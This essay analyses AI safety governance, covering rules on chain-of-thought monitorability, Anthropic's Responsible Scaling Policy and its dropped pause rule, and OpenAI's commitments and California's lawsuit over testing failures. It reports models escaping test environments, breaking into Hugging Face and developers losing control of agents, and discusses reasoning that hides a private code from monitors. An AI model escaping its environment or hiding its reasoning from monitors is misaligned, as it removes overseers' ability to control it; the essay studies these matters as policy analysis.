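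However, the inspector can check very little without access to the training records. Davies and Bearman mostly left the causes of poor monitorability out of their five measures, partly because outsiders often cannot verify those causes and companies regard their training methods as commercially sensitive. Anthropic's accidents show that a company could break such a rule unintentionally. A ban on grading reasoning would be hard to evade only if the company kept complete logs and let an outsider read them.

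A method standard can also lock in a technique after a better one appears. Anwar and colleagues found a way to train reasoning to be more informative, which a flat ban on training pressure would outlaw. The model writes several pieces of reasoning *z* for the same question *x*, each leading to an answer *o*. The reward for each piece is

log p(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log p̄(*o* | *x*),

divided by the length of the answer. The first term measures how likely the answer is after its own reasoning, and the second how likely it is on average across all the pieces. If the reasoning is decoration, the terms are equal and the reward is zero. A penalty discourages the model from changing what its words mean and so inventing a private code. Applied to the model that had learned to reason briefly, this training recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability on the science questions and kept 80 percent of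 the savings in length. The method is new and might fail on frontier models, but a rule should leave room to find out.

Anthropic's own rules quickly became outdated. Its first policy, from September 2023, set figures for its tests, including the share of computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities. The company replaced some of those figures 13 months later because specific methods can go out of date, and it now calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

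A rule that names a method can also reward companies for complying only on paper. A company could publish a constitution of platitudes, train on it briefly and satisfy the rule. It could also train a model to write tidy reasoning that scores 4 out of 4 for legibility but has little to do with its answers.

Finally, a method standard can favour companies that already use the method. American air-pollution rules of 1979 in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gas, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981) traces this to an alliance of environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal, who stood to lose customers if power stations could switch to low-sulphur coal instead. In AI, a compulsory constitution would suit Anthropic, which already has the tools and staff for it. A limit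 on opaque serial depth would suit companies with conventional transformers and hurt any rival that had invested in looped models.

### Sunset dates, equivalence clauses and outcome tests

Legislators can limit the damage from an outdated method by giving the rule a sunset date, after which it lapses unless they renew it. The American Clean Air Act takes a milder approach, requiring a review of the standards for new plants at least every eight years. Eight years is far too long for AI, given how soon Anthropic replaced its own figures. But a short sunset is risky because a deadlocked legislature could let the rule lapse just as models became more dangerous. A compulsory review every year or two, with the old rule in force until a new one replaces it, would avoid that risk.

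An equivalence clause lets a company replace a required method with another if it shows that the result is at least as good. The Clean Air Act has one that applies when regulators prescribe equipment or working practices. Davies and Bearman describe a similar idea for AI from the researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who would have developers show that any move away from the chain of thought does not reduce monitorability. An equivalence clause would reduce the advantage of incumbents and leave room for methods like that of Anwar and colleagues. But equivalence is harder to show for AI safety than for pollution, which can be measured in tonnes, because AI safety has no comparable unit.

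GPT-6 Astra would be a hard case. OpenAI reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol but better aligned, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A clause that compared only monitorability would block the model, while one that compared overall safety might allow it. But if the system that raised those flags relied on the reasoning text, some of the drop could reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

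A regulator can add an outcome test to its requirements on training methods. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) outlines the evidence a developer might present. The developer would first show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and then that any reasoning it does write out can be monitored. A looped model might fail the first part even if its developer had never graded its reasoning, so the test would cover the gap in OpenAI's promise.

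Researchers have not yet agreed on a pass mark for such a test. Until they do, a workable rule would forbid developers from grading reasoning text, with exceptions for methods that do better on published tests, and would require the same tests of every new architecture.

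## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its pause rule

A developer can also impose a safety condition on itself, and Anthropic was the first frontier developer to publish one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out which protections the company needed before it could train or release a model with certain dangerous abilities, and required the company to pause if those protections were not ready. Anthropic loosened the policy several times and dropped the pause rule in February 2026. Nine months later, it announced that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

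### The promise of 2023

The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. A chess program would be level 1, and the chatbots of 2023 were level 2. Level 3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Each level had its own protections against misuse and theft of the model weights. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them once it better understood what such models could do.

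The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that keep the risks acceptable.

To catch new abilities early, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. A low enough score was supposed to mean that the model would stay below the danger threshold even with six times as much effective compute. This buffer left some room for error, since the next test would come at four times.

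After a year, Anthropic reported where it had fallen short of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced a specified test of autonomy without amending the policy. Some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason in writing before answering. In one field, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody knew how to make such predictions with confidence. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case, but the missing buffer was still a serious gap because the testing schedule depended on it. In October 2024, version 2 of the policy dropped the sixfold figure and allowed six months between tests instead of three.

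### How the escape clause grew

The 2023 policy had an exception for "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe unless stopped. If AI could help with the defence, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

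Version 2 widened an exception first written for an emergency involving a rogue state, so that an ordinary competitor could trigger it. If another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its requirements "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would decide whether these conditions were met. Its reasoning relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already create. Anthropic promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

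Under version 2, if a model needed level 3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. If it could not find any, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

Other changes adjusted the triggers. The original policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stricter protections. In version 2, this ability led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that the degree of ability it had first envisaged warranted level 3. In version 2.1, of March 2025, the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. That is reasonable, but the commitment had also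 been a way to ensure that the rules for level 4 existed before anyone needed them.

### The test in May 2025

The policy's main test came with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025 under level 3 protections. The relevant threshold was an ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed this threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed it. In one trial, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

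The company had published its plans for level 3 the previous October, with four layers of protection against misuse:

- Access controls reserve looser safeguards for vetted users, such as safety testers.
- Classifiers, small models trained to recognise dangerous content, read each request and each answer. They score an answer while the model is still writing it, so they can cut it off midway.
- Slower monitoring looks at conversations afterwards. A cheap model scans them and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.
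- A response team patches newly discovered ways round the safeguards.

Anthropic planned to protect the weights by requiring more than one person to approve access, making that access temporary, and planting fake weights to reveal intruders.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard. Previously, the only insiders the standard didn't have to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a weapons disaster would most likely involve many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. It also said that few employees were in a position to steal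 a model.

The argument has some force, although a single thief could also put an unguarded copy in many hands by publishing it. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic rewrote part of the standard the week before it was due to be held to it, and no outsider had to agree to the change.

Because the protections were ready for the launch, Anthropic did not have to pause. The episode showed that the rule could make a company build safeguards on time, but not whether the company would pause if they were late.

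### Why Anthropic gave up the rule

When Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy in February 2026, it published an assessment of the policy's first two and a half years. The company credited the rule with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and found that meeting level 3 had been feasible at a reasonable cost. Other developers had adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union had since begun to require them.

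The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed one, the evidence of danger would be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it was in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such trials finished.

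Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which ranks the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought a company would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its own levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

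Anthropic now describes the problem as one of collective action. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

### Company plans and advice to the industry

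Version 3 therefore has two sets of measures. One is what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other is what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The current text, version 3.4 of July 2026, has four thresholds:

| What AI models can do | What Anthropic plans to do | What it thinks every frontier developer should be able to argue |
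|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the level 3 protections or better | Neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes catastrophe by individuals or small teams significantly more likely |
| Replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons | Apply protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | The same holds for well-funded teams, which probably requires security near SL4 |
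| Sabotage important work, because people rely on them heavily and give them wide access | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them | The models will not commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and search all critical development work, assess alignment, improve attacks on its own safeguards, and report the results | Even the strongest attackers and malicious insiders, including the chief executive, gain little help towards catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

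In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard itself. The gap is widest in the last row, where the company promises work but the recommendation calls for a result. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, makes a similar comparison. At the automated-research threshold, the old rule would have stopped the company, while the new one commits it to pursuing goals in a public plan called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI notes that Anthropic says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

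The Roadmap does have some substance. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for reporting them through its bug bounty programme. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared the results with bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October. Anthropic can change its goals, but has said it will try not to weaken them merely because it cannot reach them.

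Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each must describe the dangers the company considered, the evidence about its models, the protections in place and the remaining risk, and argue that the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, including that hidden and severe misalignment is "very unlikely". It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude.

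The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead. If a decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time.

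### What is left of the pause

An appendix contains what remains of the old rule. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold, and makes Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
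- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection. It will delay as long as it needs to.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

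Suppose two rivals are a month behind Anthropic, one careful and the other careless. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a large enough lead does not apply, because a month is too short. Its promise to delay if competitors are also safe does not apply either, because the careless rival cannot show that its risks are contained. A single careless company close to the frontier is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises, and this is also when a pause would hurt it most. Both promises also require strong evidence about companies that keep their work secret, so neither applies when that evidence is missing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

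Other developers' policies also took rivals' behavior into account. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer: whether the company followed its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's version 2 both allow the company to relax an existing duty if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's appendix creates no duty to delay unless its rivals are either far behind or demonstrably careful.

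### Measuring a doubling of progress

The automated-research threshold now determines when these promises apply, and Anthropic has struggled to define it. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and AI doing the research is plausibly a major reason.

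The policy illustrates the doubling with numbers. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples the computing power it uses and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Its effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice the normal pace, the developer makes two normal years of progress in one, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. At *k* times the normal pace, the yearly growth factor is 9<sup>*k*</sup>.

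Whether the threshold is met depends on the cause of the speedup as well as its size. A developer could reach 81 by buying 27 times as much computing power while its algorithms improved threefold as usual. That would double the pace but not meet the threshold, because automation would have contributed little. The threshold would be met if computing power grew threefold and AI systems doing research made the algorithms 27 times as efficient.

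Anthropic has rewritten the threshold repeatedly:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Splits it into full automation of entry-level research work and dramatic acceleration |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Describes the acceleration as two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies that this means the progress of AI, as opposed to the productivity of researchers |
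| 3.4, July 2026 | Rules out cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows |

Some of these changes corrected confusions. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress, because they may still have to wait for computing power. The July change deals with AI that only offsets a slowdown. Suppose that the easy ideas run out and that, without AI's help, progress would fall from ninefold to threefold a year, which is half the normal pace because ninefold progress would then take two years. If AI tools restore ninefold progress, they have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, since it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that do the same.

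The changes also raised some thresholds. The 2025 policy had a threshold for automating entry-level research work. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy. The current policy has no equivalent lower threshold, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add one.

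Even with a clear definition, the pace of research is difficult to measure. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, studied Anthropic's pace with access to internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main estimate that progress was running at about twice the March 2024 to October 2025 rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the policy's illustrative baseline, that range would correspond to between 17-fold and 729-fold growth a year, and the threshold would be 81-fold.

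### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Some of those people probably worked there. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people since its founding, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He treats this as a strength of the company's strategy, but it also means that Anthropic benefited from its reputation for keeping such commitments.

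Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He grants that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

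The old policy's warning covers only part of what Anthropic did. The exception in version 2 applied when a rival was crossing a threshold without safeguards, and Anthropic did not claim in February 2026 that this had happened. It removed the general promise in advance, using its power to amend the policy with the board's approval. The policy did not forbid this, but a promise gives little protection to the people who rely on it if the company can withdraw it before it becomes difficult to keep.

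Karnofsky also argues that a hard rule distorts the assessment of risk. Under the old policy, a judgment that a model had crossed a high threshold could have halted the company's main work for an unknown period. This gave whoever made the judgment a strong reason to find the evidence inconclusive, especially when the tests were ambiguous. Anthropic's record fits this reasonably well. It treated Opus 4 as if the model had crossed the weapons threshold when the safeguards were ready, and it wrote the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 when the consequence was having to write one. It never had to make such a judgment when the consequence would have been a pause.

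Removing the pause is one way to reduce this incentive. Another is to have someone else make the judgement, and Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether it is adequate. Karnofsky also objected that the highest security targets were infeasible. That is a good reason not to promise to meet them by a certain date, but a weaker reason not to pause, because the rule existed for cases in which Anthropic had a dangerous model but could not yet secure it.

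### The threshold met in November 2026

The new policy was tested within months, when Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The figure behind this disagreement was 1.97, the factor METR calculated from the numbers in the private version of Anthropic's report (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to 76-fold growth and a factor of two to 81-fold growth. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

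Anthropic's position changed in the documents it filed for its upcoming public share sale. In an amended prospectus, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment, filed on 10 November and quoted by Zinner, it said it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it expects. Waiting for proof would have meant relying on models that earlier research had already produced. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration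 it expected, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them.

According to the Swedish news item *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), the Financial Times then reported, just before Anthropic's stock market debut, that the company had activated part of its policy. The filing indicates that this part was the automated-research threshold. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have needed the matching protections before continuing. Under version 3.4, it has to carry out the plans in the last row of the table above, several of which were already under way, and report on them with outside review. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

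It is unclear whether the promises about competitors now apply. They depend on whether Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and the company based its determination on future models without saying when it expected them. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about its rivals. When it updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still current.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also delayed its next large training run. In his essay, Amodei presents these as voluntary steps towards the legislation he proposes, and still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The release pause was a decision by the chief executive,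 who can reverse it without breaking any rule in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

These events give some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Nine months after giving up the pause rule, Anthropic declared a threshold met based on a forecast, which a company facing an automatic shutdown would have had a strong reason to avoid. However, its models had also improved a great deal by then, and investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus. Anthropic may even have had a commercial reason to announce that the threshold had been met. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of the rival developer xAI. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, alleged that Anthropic was telling potential investors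 that recursive self-improvement was its competitive advantage.

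## OpenAI's agreements with attorneys general and with Microsoft

Anthropic could drop its pause rule because nobody else was a party to it. A company that makes the same promise in a contract needs the other party's consent to withdraw it, and the other party can sue if the company breaks it. OpenAI made several safety promises in this form in October 2025, when it needed two state attorneys general to accept its plan to reorganise.

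### Why two states could set terms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It later created a for-profit arm to raise money, and in 2024 it planned to free that arm from the nonprofit's control. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court to protect a charity's assets and purpose. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

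Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to change the plan. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation also holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors.

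Jennings agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. Bonta's office signed a similar list and told Fortune (2025) that it would "not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan". Both officials had bargaining power because a lawsuit could have delayed the reorganisation and unsettled investors.

### The safety committee and the directors' duty

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest version of the terms. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance the two. A director who voted to release an unsafe model to protect revenue would breach this duty. But the director could argue that a fast release serves the mission by keeping OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival. It would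 be hard to prove that money was the real reason.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A separate contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

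The arrangement specifies who decides (the committee) and what it can block (a model's release), but sets no fixed trigger or requirement. The committee can be stricter than OpenAI's safety framework by stopping a model that passes every test in it, but nothing obliges the committee to stop a model that fails. Release is the only step the memorandum expressly allows the committee to halt. The committee could probably also restrict training or internal use as a safeguard, but the memorandum leaves that open. This matters because some of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been released.

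The two states also obtained a commitment on OpenAI's 2018 Charter. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Jennings's terms require the company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. California's require it to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC [the new company] will use." A court would find it much easier to order OpenAI to keep the Charter on its website than to order it to help a competitor.

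### Who can enforce the terms

Bonta's office can monitor OpenAI in several ways:

- OpenAI must give 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the company, a change in the company's mission, a material weakening of the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- It must also give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority.
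- Senior executives must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
- The office can hire experts to review a transaction that requires notice, and the nonprofit must reimburse reasonable costs.

These rights provide access to information but no veto. If OpenAI announced a plan to shrink the committee's powers, Bonta would have to persuade the company to reconsider or find legal grounds to block the plan.

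Disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent, which makes it much stronger than a policy that a company's board can amend. But the memorandum sets no fine for a breach and no automatic consequence, such as a halt to releases until OpenAI complies. California agreed not to object to the reorganisation on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, so a serious falsehood might reopen the whole deal. Reversing the reorganisation would still be very hard after investors had bought shares relying on it.

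The people the mission is meant to benefit are not parties to the memorandum, so they have to ask the attorney general to act. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, has asked Bonta to assess whether the foundation's governance and its adherence to the commitments provide independent oversight. Bonta can refuse, and a future attorney general could agree to loosen the terms without the coalition's consent.

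### The first year

Critics disagreed about how much the states had won. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to the charitable mission but substantially better than OpenAI's first proposal.

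Some evidence against Weissman's view came out in May 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Kolter testified that the safety committee had formally requested model delays twice, without pushback, and that its requests for more data had delayed models in practice on many other occasions. The testimony shows that the committee uses its power, although nobody outside knows which models it delayed, for how long or why.

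Not For Private Gain (2026) then checked 20 commitments against the public record. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, largely because nothing public contradicted this. The other seven were doubtful, only partly met or not yet due. The campaign opposed the reorganisation, and one of its lawyers now represents organisations that are suing OpenAI, so its judgements deserve some caution. The gaps in the record are easier to verify:

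| Commitment | Public evidence by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The committee has a contractual right to approve safety actions | OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security" |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No sign of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| Within a year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | OpenAI had named nobody, with about a month left |
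| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | No report yet, though the first was nearly due |

The lack of staff may matter most, because it leaves part-time board members dependent on the company to tell them what is going wrong. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the escapes from test environments that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

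### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. The state did not frame the case as a breach of the 2025 memorandum, although the memorandum could still serve as evidence of what OpenAI had committed to do.

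The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes the safeguards used in its public models when it experiments with new ones. Much of the case therefore concerns a developer's conduct before release. OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

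California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its safeguards were strong. If a court agrees, published promises will be partly enforceable, because a company that falsely tells customers it monitors its tests may have deceived them even if no contract required the monitoring. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

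The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, repayment of money that OpenAI improperly obtained, surrender of related profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for every Californian who had seen a misleading statement, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion.

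An order to abate the nuisance could matter more than the money. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it while knowing the danger. A judge in the OpenAI case could, for example, forbid further hacking tests until specified monitoring was running. That would make testing conditional on safety, which the 2025 memorandum does not clearly do.

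OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company pointed to its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Other labs' failures may help OpenAI argue that its conduct was not unreasonable for the industry, but they are no defence to the charge that it misled people about its own safeguards.

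Outside organisations are also suing under the same statute. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs do not need a contract with the companies, but since 2004 private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property.

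### Microsoft and the definition of AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft, a major investor and cloud supplier, negotiated their contract without public officials, and its terms differ greatly from those OpenAI agreed with attorneys general. Under the original deal, Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

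The companies revised these terms on the day OpenAI completed its reorganisation. According to their joint announcement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The new terms said when three commercial rights would end, and for two of them this depended on the panel:

| Right | When it would end under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
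| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | In 2032, whether or not AGI had arrived |

These terms allocate commercial rights and do not impose safety requirements. If the panel found that OpenAI had built AGI, OpenAI would keep more of its revenue, but it would not have to test the system, secure it or delay its release. The announcement gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but did not define them. It also limited the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology before a declaration. That limit was far above the computing power used for the leading models of the time, and it applied only to Microsoft's use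 of OpenAI's property.

The panel would be a poor model for a body that judges safety, because the companies' disputes before it would not be about danger. OpenAI would gain from an early finding and Microsoft from a late one, so each would have reason to dispute the definition.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the contract again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Ending the payments had been the main financial effect of a finding of AGI. The companies removed that effect six months after announcing the panel, and they needed only each other's agreement to do so.

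### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that lets it elect most of the company's directors. Its trustees were to have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust's strongest power is therefore to replace the directors who decide on a release. OpenAI's committee can intervene in the release itself, which is faster and less drastic. Trustees who disagreed with one launch might hesitate to remove directors over it.

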